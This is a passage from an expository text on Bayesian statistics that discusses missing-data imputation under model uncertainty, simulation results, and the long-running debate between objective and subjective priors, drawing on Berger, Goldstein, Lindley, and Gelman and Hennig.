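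The identity is exact even when the chance that a value is missing depends on the outcome, because it multiplies the density of the explanatory variables by the density of the outcomes given them. In a model without X₁, the weights do not depend on the imputed values, but no correction is needed because the outcome gives no information about X₁.

The objection applies more to the simulation than to the identity. When many values are missing, few draws made without using the outcome will fit it well. Suppose the slope, the error variance and the distribution of X₁ and X₂ are known. For one missing value in Thomadakis and Ntzoufras's example, with a typical outcome, the uneven weights make 1,000 draws equivalent to about 600 equally weighted ones. For 46 missing values drawn together, the fraction is about 0.6⁴⁶, less than one in a billion, so the average would depend on the few draws that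 happened to fit best. The actual method also averages over the slope and the error variance, which makes the weights less uneven, but a few draws could still dominate the average.

When few values are missing, the risk is small. Arnold and Ly cut the number of imputations from 500 to 50 with about 5 per cent of each variable's values missing, and the final results hardly changed. Clyde suggests using the outcome when proposing the missing values, though this may slow movement among models. Thomadakis and Ntzoufras also asked for experiments in which missingness depends on the outcome, which would be the natural test.

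### Simulated data

In their first experiment, García-Donato and colleagues repeated a simulation by Yang and co-authors. Each data set had 100 rows and ten explanatory variables with a joint normal distribution, and every pair had a correlation of 0.1 or 0.5. The outcome was

y = x₁ + 2x₂ + x₆ + 2x₇ + error, with error variance 2.5,

so six of the ten variables were irrelevant. Values were missing either completely at random, meaning that the chance of a gap depended on nothing in the data, or at random in the last five variables only. Either 40 or 65 per cent of the rows had at least one gap. There were 100 data sets for each combination.

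The measure of success was a signal-to-noise ratio: the lowest posterior probability among the four relevant variables divided by the highest among the six irrelevant ones. With no gaps, the average ratio was 3.8 for a correlation of 0.1 and 4.8 for a correlation of 0.5. With gaps it was:

| Correlation | Gaps | Incomplete rows | Imputation g-prior | Deletion | SIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | completely at random | 40% | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
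| 0.1 | completely at random | 65% | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | at random | 40% | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | at random | 65% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | completely at random | 40% | 4.2 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | completely at random | 65% | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | at random | 40% | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | at random | 65% | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The new method had the highest ratio in every row. Its advantage over deletion comes mostly from sample size. When 65 per cent of the rows are incomplete, deletion leaves 385 of the 1,100 values in the table, while imputation uses about 1,000. With a correlation of 0.5 and values missing completely at random, the average probability of x₁ was 0.86 with deletion and 1 with the new method.

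The poor results for SIAS are harder to interpret. Deletion had a higher ratio than SIAS in seven of the eight settings, which is strange because SIAS uses more of the data. But García-Donato and colleagues took the SIAS figures from the 2005 paper rather than running it themselves, and that paper used vague priors on the slopes and made no adjustment for the number of variables tested. Thomadakis and Ntzoufras ask whether SIAS and García-Donato and colleagues' method would agree if SIAS ran for long enough. They should if they used the same priors and the same distribution for the explanatory variables, because both would then be calculating the same posterior probabilities. The gap in the table may therefore come from the priors as much as from the imputation method.

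The experiment also suits the new method, because the explanatory variables really were normal.

Another experiment tested whether x₁ mattered when the outcome depended only on x₂. The two variables had a correlation of 0.7, and 60 or 75 per cent of the values of x₁ were missing. Imputation tended to strengthen the evidence for x₁ slightly beyond what the full data gave, because the imputed values of x₁ came largely from x₂. Deletion weakened the evidence.

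### The ozone data and a second route

García-Donato and colleagues also tested the method on real data, 178 measurements of atmospheric ozone with seven explanatory variables. They removed 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the values of five of the variables, which left about 37, 60 or 74 per cent of the rows incomplete, and did this 1,000 times for each percentage. For every variable and percentage, the new method gave probabilities closer to those from the full data than deleting the incomplete rows did, and its probabilities varied less from one set of gaps to the next. This comparison measures how closely each method reproduces the full-data result, which may itself be wrong. García-Donato and colleagues consider the variables close enough to normal, but MacEachern sees substantial departures from normality and linearity in the data and would build a different model.

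Mulder (2025), in *Comment on García-Donato et al. (2025) "Model uncertainty and missing data"*, reached almost the same probabilities for the ozone data with a different method, which lets the analyst use Rubin's rules directly. When a smaller model is the full model with some slopes set to zero, and its prior matches the full model's, the Bayes factor for the smaller model is the posterior density of those slopes at zero divided by their prior density at zero, both under the full model. For the balance, the posterior density of the bias at zero is 0.180 and the prior density is 0.399. The ratio is 0.45, so the Bayes factor for a bias is 1/0.45, or 2.2, as before.

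Both densities belong to a single model, so the analyst can impute from that model without knowing any model probabilities. In the balance example, the posterior density at zero, averaged over values of the lost reading drawn from M₁, is exactly 0.180. Mulder gets the prior density from O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor instead of a g-prior. Imputations based on a minimal fraction of the data would be unrealistically scattered, so Mulder bases the imputed values for this prior on all the observed data. The prior therefore uses more of the data than a strict fractional prior would.

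### When the explanatory variables are not normal

Deleting rows with missing values does not require a distribution for the explanatory variables, so a wrong distribution cannot affect it. The experiment on Boston house prices tests this, because two of the five variables with missing values, taxes and highway access, have distributions with two separate peaks. Deletion came somewhat closer than imputation to the full-data probabilities for these two. Imputation came closer for most of the variables without missing values, because it kept more rows.

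The damage can be much worse. Franssen (2025), in *Contributed discussion on "Model uncertainty and missing data"*, simulated 1,000 rows in which the outcome depended on X₂ with slope 1 and not on X₁. Given X₁, X₂ had an exponential distribution, which is skewed and never negative, but the imputation treated the two variables as jointly normal. When X₂ was missing wherever X₁ was negative, the estimated slopes were −0.60 for X₁ and 2.09 for X₂, with variances of only about 0.01. In a second simulation, X₂ was missing wherever the product of X₁ and the outcome was close to zero, and the estimates were −0.90 and 3.03. The true model, with X₂ alone, then had a posterior probability of 0.22 per cent, compared with 99.78 per cent for the model with both variables. In both simulations the missingness was ignorable, because it depended only on observed values.

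Ji, Alexander and Craiu used data sets of 300 rows, with ten strongly related variables and 10 per cent of the values missing completely at random. In their worst case, the method missed a relevant variable in 55 per cent of the data sets. Some of these errors may not be due to the missing values, because strongly related variables are hard to separate even when no values are missing. The paper does not report how often the same analysis fails on complete data.

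Several discussants propose more flexible distributions. Steel and Zens would assume a hidden normal variable behind each observed one. For example, a yes-or-no answer would be "yes" when the hidden variable is positive. The covariance of the observed variables often still has an exact formula, so the imputation g-prior would work as before. Clyde considers squares and products of variables, which cannot be jointly normal with the variables themselves. She suggests imputing the original variables, calculating the squares and products from them, and using the ordinary g-prior on each completed table.

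### A variable that nobody recorded

Imputation requires some observed values. If a variable is missing in every row, the reference prior on its mean and variance gives an improper posterior, and step 1 cannot begin. In practice the analyst leaves the variable out, and the true model may then not be among the candidates.

Ferreira considers a gene variant that affects a trait but that nobody measured. Two genetic markers are equally good substitutes for it, since each equals the unmeasured variable plus independent noise. One would hope for a Bayes factor near 1 between the models with one marker each. In Ferreira's simulation of 10,000 subjects, the logarithm of the Bayes factor instead behaved like a random walk, and the Bayes factor was very strong evidence for one marker or the other about 97 per cent of the time.

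Each subject adds a random amount with mean zero to the logarithm, so the logarithm tends to move further from zero as the sample grows. If the trait rises by 1 unit for each unit of the unmeasured variable, the logarithm has a standard deviation of about 55 after 10,000 subjects, whereas a value of 5 already counts as very strong evidence. Ferreira's remedy is to add the model that contains both markers, which works only if the analyst thinks to include it. The probability of that model quickly approaches 1. The model is also wrong, but it predicts better than a model with either marker alone.

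### Values missing because of what they are

When the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, the analyst needs to model which values are missing. Ferreira describes an instrument that reports nothing when the outcome exceeds 2. If the outcome is normal with mean x₁ and variance 1, the chance that it is missing is 2 per cent when x₁ is 0 and 50 per cent when x₁ is 2. The explanatory variables therefore predict which outcomes are missing. Ferreira suggests using a regression to model this, which might also help to detect people who delete awkward results. Iqbal, Ogundimu and Rubio report that ignoring this kind of selection can make a useless variable look useful if it predicts which outcomes are missing.

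Klein and Bianco tested whether a person's knowledge can reduce the errors caused by missing values. They simulated ten explanatory variables at 100 locations on a map, with the same slopes as in the first experiment, and deleted the highest 10 or 20 per cent of each variable's values. They then compared the imputation g-prior with three analyses that used extra information. One centred the prior for the slopes on their true values, another forced the imputed values above the cut-off, and the last ruled out models with many variables. The informative priors reduced the errors, mainly by leaving out the weaker relevant variables less often, and they helped more when more values were missing. Ruling out large models seemed to work best, although that prior contained no information about the missing values.

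All the extra information in this test was correct. The true model did have few variables, and no real expert would know the slopes exactly. The results therefore indicate how much accurate knowledge can help, but not how much an ordinary elicited prior would.

Sometimes the data contain no information at all about the quantity that matters. Suppose 30 per cent of the values of a variable are missing, the observed ones have mean 50, and the mean of the missing ones is 50 + δ. The overall mean is

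0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × (50 + δ) = 50 + 0.3δ.

No observed value depends on δ, so its posterior is the same as its prior. A flat prior on δ gives the overall mean a flat posterior with infinite mass, and a larger sample with the same share of missing values does not change this. Rules that make a prior as weak as possible rely on the data to supply the information the prior lacks, which the data cannot do for δ.

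An expert who thinks the missing values are probably a little lower can still estimate the overall mean by putting a prior on δ. If that prior is normal with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, the estimate is 49.4, with a standard deviation of 0.3 from δ alone. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces the sampling error but leaves the 0.3 unchanged. Reducing the 0.3 would require following up some of the people who did not answer. Assuming that the values are missing at random gives 50 with no extra uncertainty, but this in effect uses a prior that puts all its mass on δ = 0.

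Pericchi asks whether model comparison could determine whether the gaps depend on the missing values. In this example it cannot, because a model with δ = 0 and a model with the expert's prior on δ give the observed data the same probability, so the Bayes factor is 1 for any sample size. If the two models start with equal probabilities, their probabilities stay equal, and averaging over both gives an overall mean of 49.7. The data can help only if the analyst assumes more. For example, if the complete values are known to be normal, a histogram that stops abruptly at 2 is evidence that larger values are missing. The conclusion then depends on the assumed shape, which the missing values might contradict.

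Clinical trials face this problem when patients stop taking a drug and nobody measures them afterwards. *Bayesian analysis of the causal reference-based model for missing data* (2025) puts a prior on how much of the treatment's effect persists after patients stop. In a simplified version, suppose the drug lowers blood pressure by 10 mmHg in patients who keep taking it, 30 per cent stop, and those who stop keep a fraction κ of the benefit. The average effect is 7 + 3κ mmHg, which is between 7 and 10 if κ is between 0 and 1. A uniform prior on κ gives a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Doctors can discuss whether half the benefit is likely to last more easily than they can judge a parameter with no clinical meaning. If the trial does measure some patients after they stop, the prior matters less, because those measurements are informative about κ.

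## The arguments for personal and for conventional priors

The data provide no information about a quantity like δ, so its prior has to come from someone's judgement. Two trillion growth regressions are too many to judge individually, so comparing them requires a rule for setting the priors. Most Bayesians therefore use both kinds of prior, but they disagree about which to prefer when either would work and about how to interpret the result.

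In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* published a paper from each side, with comments from other statisticians. Berger (2006), in *The case for objective Bayesian analysis*, defended choosing priors by conventional rules. Goldstein (2006), in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, defended personal judgement as the only feasible method for many important practical problems. Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, guessed that Berger and Goldstein would very likely reach similar conclusions from the same data.

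Berger thinks no single coherent system can supply the prior in every problem, though Jeffreys and Jaynes hoped for one. Statisticians can often find the best rule for a narrowly specified problem, such as estimating the correlation between two normal variables, but he thinks that in most comparisons of models they can hope for no more than a convention.

### The cost of asking

In 1993 Berger and two colleagues published a model of vehicle fuel economy with about 3,000 parameters. They had effectively no data for some of these, so they elicited priors from engineers who knew a good deal of statistics. Even so, the work was enormously difficult and expensive. The engineers' first priors were so narrow that they almost never overlapped with one another, and there was confusion about what a positive correlation meant. For the vast majority of the parameters, data existed, so the team used rule-based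 priors and the engineers spent their time improving the model. Berger adds that eliciting priors while the model is still changing wastes effort, because the final model may not contain those parameters.

Comparing models multiplies the work of specifying a personal prior. The 15 candidate variables in the crime data give 32,768 models, with 245,760 slopes in total. Garthwaite and Dickey's shortcut, which derives every smaller model's prior from the largest model's, reduces this to 15 means and 120 variances and covariances. At five minutes each, these would still take an expert more than 11 hours.

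Goldstein (2006), in *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics*, a reply to the comments, accepts simplifications of this kind in many situations. He describes a full Bayesian analysis as one for problems important enough to deserve the best possible work. The analyst justifies every judgement, tests the whole specification and shows how the answer varies among experts. A limited analysis is for problems that matter less, or for analysts who lack the skill or the money. On this view, cost is a good reason to settle for a limited analysis but does not make it as good as a full one. Berger's own project supports this, since his team paid for elicitation where the data ran out and the prior mattered most.

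Berger and Kadane also disagree about how to use an expert's time. Berger would spend it on the model. Kadane (2006) thinks that having to state a prior forces statisticians to study the subject in depth, and that this leads to better science than a "one-size-fits-all" analysis.

### Intervals that cover the truth

Rules have another advantage, which is that anyone can test them by simulation. In 1999 a psychiatrist named Mossman asked Berger how to estimate the probability θ that a patient with a positive test has the disease. If p₀ is the share of people with the disease, p₁ the share of ill people who test positive and p₂ the share of healthy people who do, Bayes' theorem gives

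θ = p₀p₁ / (p₀p₁ + (1 − p₀)p₂).

Each of the three shares comes from a separate sample. Berger suggested giving each share Jeffreys's prior, then drawing a value from each posterior and calculating θ, 10,000 times over. The interval is the middle 95 per cent of the results. Mossman set this up in a spreadsheet in a few hours.

Mossman was not a Bayesian and wanted intervals that would contain the true value in 95 per cent of repeated studies. The table gives the percentage of simulated intervals that missed the true value, with 20 people in each sample. The last three columns are non-Bayesian methods.

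| p₀, p₁, p₂ | True θ | Jeffreys's priors | Log odds | Gart–Nam | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The target is 5 per cent. Two of the other methods came closer in the first setting, but only the Bayesian intervals stayed near the target in all three, and they were also shorter on average. This is a small test, though Berger reports that the same combination of short intervals and correct coverage has appeared repeatedly.

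A personal prior does not guarantee that a 95 per cent interval will contain the true value 95 per cent of the time whatever that value is. For four readings of the laboratory's balance, the flat prior gives an interval of 0.98 mg either side of the average, which contains the true bias 95 per cent of the time whatever the bias is. The normal prior with variance 1 gives intervals that are 11 per cent shorter. They contain the true bias 95 per cent of the time if it is 1 mg, but only 38 per cent of the time if it is 5 mg. If biases in balances of this make have a standard deviation of 1 mg, the shorter intervals contain the true bias 95 per cent of the time on average, so they gain precision without losing coverage. If the standard deviation is 3 mg, they contain it only 78 per cent of the time on average.

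Goldstein considers coverage irrelevant to a full analysis. Before seeing the data, everyone should give a 95 per cent confidence interval a 95 per cent chance of being right. But once the interval is known, that probability may change, most obviously when the interval is empty. He imagines a drug that passes a test which ignores the bad effects of similar drugs. A full analysis takes those effects into account and suggests that the drug is very dangerous. He doubts that a regulator would license it on the grounds that correct decisions about unrelated drugs would balance out the likely mistake.

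That is a convincing answer when the prior information is good. The commentator Larry Wasserman raised the opposite case, in which almost all of several thousand 95 per cent intervals for physical quantities turn out to be wrong. Goldstein replied that expert knowledge is not so misleading in the real world, and that he expected personal intervals to be shorter and better centred. He also wanted statisticians to monitor whether they achieve this in practice. The record of elicited priors is not encouraging, since only 133 of the 516 experts in Cooke's studies passed the calibration test. However, few of those priors can have had the scrutiny that Goldstein's full analysis demands.

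Draper takes a position between the two in *Coherence and calibration*. He holds that all Bayesian work is subjective and needs both coherence and good calibration, and that diffuse priors help with calibration in some cases but not others.

### Results that do not rest on the analyst's opinion

Berger observes that scientists often come to statisticians for objective validation of their work. Most of the scientists in a drug trial work for the company that hopes to sell the drug, so regulators prefer methods that leave out those scientists' opinions. There are exceptions, such as medical devices, for which he thinks the subjective approach is arguably essential. In his *Rejoinder*, he adds his impression that an expert witness in a United States court may not state a probability of guilt, only evidence such as a Bayes factor, so the witness has to separate prior opinion from the information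 in the data.

This separation works if each hypothesis fixes the probability of the evidence, as when a genetic trait has a known frequency. It fails if one hypothesis has an unknown parameter, because the Bayes factor then depends on the prior for that parameter.

Berger also defends the word "objective". He agrees that no data analysis is truly objective, but thinks no other name for these priors will carry as much weight outside statistics. Goldstein compares this to promising a money-back guarantee because customers like the sound of it, and then explaining that there are no refunds. In ordinary use, he says, a judgement is objective if the evidence for it would compel any rational person to accept it. He would call an analysis objective if the data led to roughly the same conclusion under every reasonable prior. He suggests the name "formal Bayes" for an analysis that merely uses a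 neutral prior.

For the 100 readings that averaged 0.3 mg, widening the normal prior from 1 to 1,000 mg hardly moved the estimate of the bias but reversed the odds. So for people with priors in that range, the estimate is objective in Goldstein's sense and the odds are not. If every laboratory adopted the expected-posterior prior, they would all report odds of 6.2 to 1. This would help a regulator, because no laboratory could choose whichever width suited it. Agreeing on a rule would make the calculation reproducible, but it wouldn't make the conclusion objective, because someone whose own prior leads to even odds would have no reason to change their mind.

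Other commentators were harsher. O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", admitting that his language was deliberately dramatic. He still considered weakly informative priors essential in practice and objected only to overstating their role. Fienberg (2006), in *Does it Make Sense to be an “Objective Bayesian”?*, thought that only one of the two sides was a school of thought, and Goldstein counted him as an ally.

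### Lindley's change of mind

In *The philosophy of statistics* (2000), Dennis Lindley describes how, over 50 years, he moved from frequentist statistics to objective Bayes and then to the subjective view.

He argues against the idea that people with the same knowledge must have the same probabilities. He finds it hard to say what "the same knowledge" means, and points out that nobody has satisfactorily calculated such probabilities without reference to a person. Attempts usually start from a state of ignorance, which leads to the same failure of conglomerability as other uniform distributions over the integers. Sorting the integers into groups of two odd numbers and one even number gives an even number probability 1/3, and sorting them into groups of two even numbers and one odd number gives 2/3.

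His simpler objection is that ignorance about a real quantity does not exist. A statistician can be ignorant about a Greek letter, but anyone who knows what the letter stands for already knows something about its value. He challenges his readers to name a real quantity about which they are truly ignorant. The bias of a balance does not qualify, because it cannot exceed the balance's capacity.

This is a strong argument against treating a rule-based prior as a description of ignorance. It is weaker against Berger's position, because a convention need not describe anybody's state of mind. Berger says that objectivity can be defined only relative to a frame of reference, consisting of the model and the goal of the analysis. He accepts that this leads to violations of the likelihood principle, as with the two inspectors who tested weights under different plans, but considers them extremely minor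 in practice. A user of the resulting posterior then has to rely on its coverage and reproducibility, and cannot treat it as odds at which anyone would bet.

Lindley adds that the model is as personal as the prior, because two statisticians may choose different models for the same data. He sees the apparent objectivity of science as a consensus that forms as data accumulate and opinions converge. Berger agrees that the choice of model typically affects the answer much more than the prior on its parameters does. He leaves model choice out of the debate because of tradition and because people regard models as testable.

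However, tests do not always settle the choice. The statistician Laurie Davies fitted three distributions to measurements of copper in drinking water, and all three fitted well but gave very different confidence intervals for the centre. A conventional prior cannot remove opinion from such an analysis, and a careful personal prior on the centre would have little effect unless the statistician also had an informed opinion about the shape of the distribution.

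### Whether coherence helps in practice

The main argument for personal priors is that Savage's theorem supports them. Berger replies that nobody can use the theorem as it stands. A complete prior for an unknown number specifies infinitely many probabilities, but an expert can state only a few of them, none exactly. The analyst fills in the rest, often in ways that break coherence. Many analysts choose a shape that makes the algebra easy for the planned experiment, so two experiments on the same quantity lead to different priors. An expert who spent three hours on the prior for a correlation would almost certainly give a different prior if those three hours also had to cover four other parameters. Coherence alone is also easy to achieve, since a person who estimates every positive quantity as 17.35426, whatever the data, is coherent.

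Andrew Gelman and Yuling Yao make a related criticism in their 2020 paper *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, which includes the incoherence of subjective priors among the holes. They argue that if people could reliably express what they know as a distribution, they could look at the data and write down the posterior directly, without Bayes' theorem. Defenders of personal priors therefore have to explain why people's judgements are better before seeing the data than after. The argument does not prove that any particular prior contains a contradiction, and the chemist who obtained eight model probabilities from a few stated ones could not easily have written down the eight directly.

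Lindley answers that his theory assumes only that people would want to measure their uncertainty if they knew how. He compares uncertainty to the moon's distance, which people believe exists even if they cannot measure it. The comparison is not quite fair, because better measurements of that distance agree with each other, whereas people's stated probabilities change with the order and wording of the questions.

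Suppose an expert says that a balance's bias has median 0 and quartiles of −0.67 and 0.67 mg, and has nothing to add. A normal prior with standard deviation 1 mg and a Cauchy prior with scale 0.67 mg both fit these judgements, and both are coherent. If four readings then average 5 mg, the estimate of the bias is 4.0 mg under the normal prior and 4.9 mg under the Cauchy. Coherence restricts how the expert's stated judgements fit together, for example by ruling out certain sets of correlations, but it does not determine the prior's shape. In this example, the analyst chooses the shape by habit.

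Rule-based priors have the opposite problem of failing strict tests of coherence, even in simple cases. After any single reading x of the balance, the flat prior gives probability 1/2 to the bias being below x. A gambler can exploit this by betting at even odds that the bias is below x, but only when x is positive. If the bias is zero or negative, the gambler wins every bet. If it is 0.5 mg, the gambler wins 72 per cent of them. The gambler expects to profit whatever the bias is, but the advantage shrinks towards zero as the bias grows, so the flat prior still passes Heath and Sudderth's weaker test.

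Berger concludes that protection against every such bettor is too much to ask of a method for communicating information. In his example, one right Haar prior produces intervals with exactly the right coverage for the correlation between two normal variables. It also produces a marginalization paradox, because no prior on the correlation alone leads to the same posterior. Bernardo's reference prior avoids the paradox in this problem.

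### Gelman and Hennig's proposal

Gelman and Hennig (2017), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, propose avoiding both words where possible. They replace "objective" with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and "subjective" with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. They also recommend investigating stability, meaning how the conclusions change under other reasonable choices and with new data. Unlike "subjective" and "objective", which are hard to combine, these virtues can all be present in one analysis.

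Judged this way, personal priors do well because they are honest about the analyst's own position, and rule-based priors do well because their users try to justify them by clear, general principles. Gelman and Hennig criticize both approaches for not letting data refute a prior. For example, someone may judge that the order of a series of zeros and ones is irrelevant, as de Finetti's theorem requires, and then observe 20 zeros, then 20 ones, then 10 more zeros. If they are strictly coherent, they cannot now decide that the order matters.

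The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers replied that this is true only of a person who had given every other model probability zero. A calculation supports him. One alternative model is that each result repeats the previous one with an unknown probability, which has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. This model makes the observed sequence about 20 billion times as probable as the model in which order is irrelevant and the chance of a one has a uniform prior. A person who had given the alternative one chance in a million would end up with odds of 20,000 to 1 in its favour. The reply does not help with a pattern that nobody thought of beforehand. Wagenmakers also argued that data can test a prior, because the prior and the likelihood together make predictions. This is true of a proper prior, but an improper prior makes no prediction until some data have come in.

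Gelman and Hennig favour checking a model against the data and revising it, including the prior, when it fails. They concede that this is philosophically incoherent but say that no coherent alternative is available.

Most of the discussants liked the virtues, but several doubted that new words would change much. The historian of statistics Stephen Stigler thought the proposal "merely moves the problem down the road", since terms like "impartiality" and "transparency" have also been misused. Harry Crane feared that researchers would pursue the appearance of virtue, as they now pursue the appearance of objectivity. Christian Robert considered the plan too idealistic, because most users of statistics can't or won't spell out their assumptions. Robert Winkler found that only three of 31 articles in a recent issue of a leading statistics journal used "subjective" or "objective", which suggests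 that the dispute over labels matters less to working statisticians than to those who write about foundations.

Simon French, who describes himself as a card-carrying subjective Bayesian, welcomed the virtues as a way of working with other people. He also asked what they imply for risk analyses in which data are sparse and experts supply most of the information. In reply, Gelman and Hennig mainly advised making the sources of a model's assumptions explicit, which is helpful but doesn't settle how much weight the experts should get.

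Of the virtues on the list, stability has the clearest practical consequences for priors over models. In the growth data with 67 candidate variables, equally defensible rules gave penalties from 9.4 to 574 for adding one variable. An economist who followed the list would report results across that range instead of citing one rule as the objective choice.

### Rules for some parameters and judgement for others

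Analysts often combine personal and conventional priors. Berger calls it common and reasonable to elicit priors for the parameters of interest and to use rules for the rest. The benchmark prior for regression instead puts improper priors on the intercept and σ and a proper conventional prior on the slopes. An economist who uses it and states an expected number of variables adds one personal judgement. García-Donato and colleagues kept the improper priors on the common parameters in their 2025 method for missing values, but an analyst still has to supply any opinion about values whose chance of being missing depends on the values themselves.

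Some statisticians look for priors between the personal and the conventional. Clyde suggested in 2025 that this method's prior might satisfy philosophical critics of the g-prior. If so, it is a convention that a person could come closer to believing. Gelman had looked for a middle way in a 2006 blog post with the same title as Berger's paper, *The case for objective Bayesian analysis*. He agreed with much of the paper but preferred vague, proper priors combined with model checks.

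Berger warns that a vague proper prior is safe only if it approximates a good rule-based one. For example, when the readings of the nine balances varied no more than random error would produce, a prior of 1/τ on the standard deviation τ of the biases gave a median of 0.03 or 0.001 mg, depending on where the analyst cut it off. Berger recommends a prior for the variance τ² proportional to 1/τ, which is a flat prior on τ. For the same readings, this gives a median of about 0.5 mg without a cut-off. He also criticizes analysts who praise subjective Bayes and then use flat priors, or adjust a prior until the answer "looks nice". He accepts that such methods can work very well, but says that they have the guarantees of neither approach and need some other validation.

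To combine the approaches, he advises running the analysis with a rule-based prior as well as the personal one. If the answers differ substantially, the analyst should find out which feature of the personal prior is responsible and whether anyone vouched for it. The chemist gave the pressure a probability of 0.1 of mattering. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of an effect raises this to 0.36, whereas the rule that starts every variable at one half gives 0.83. The difference comes entirely from the chemist's deliberate judgement, so the chemist has good reason to keep the lower figure. In the balance example, the gap between 4.0 and 4.9 mg comes from the shape of the prior's tails, which nobody had asked the expert about.
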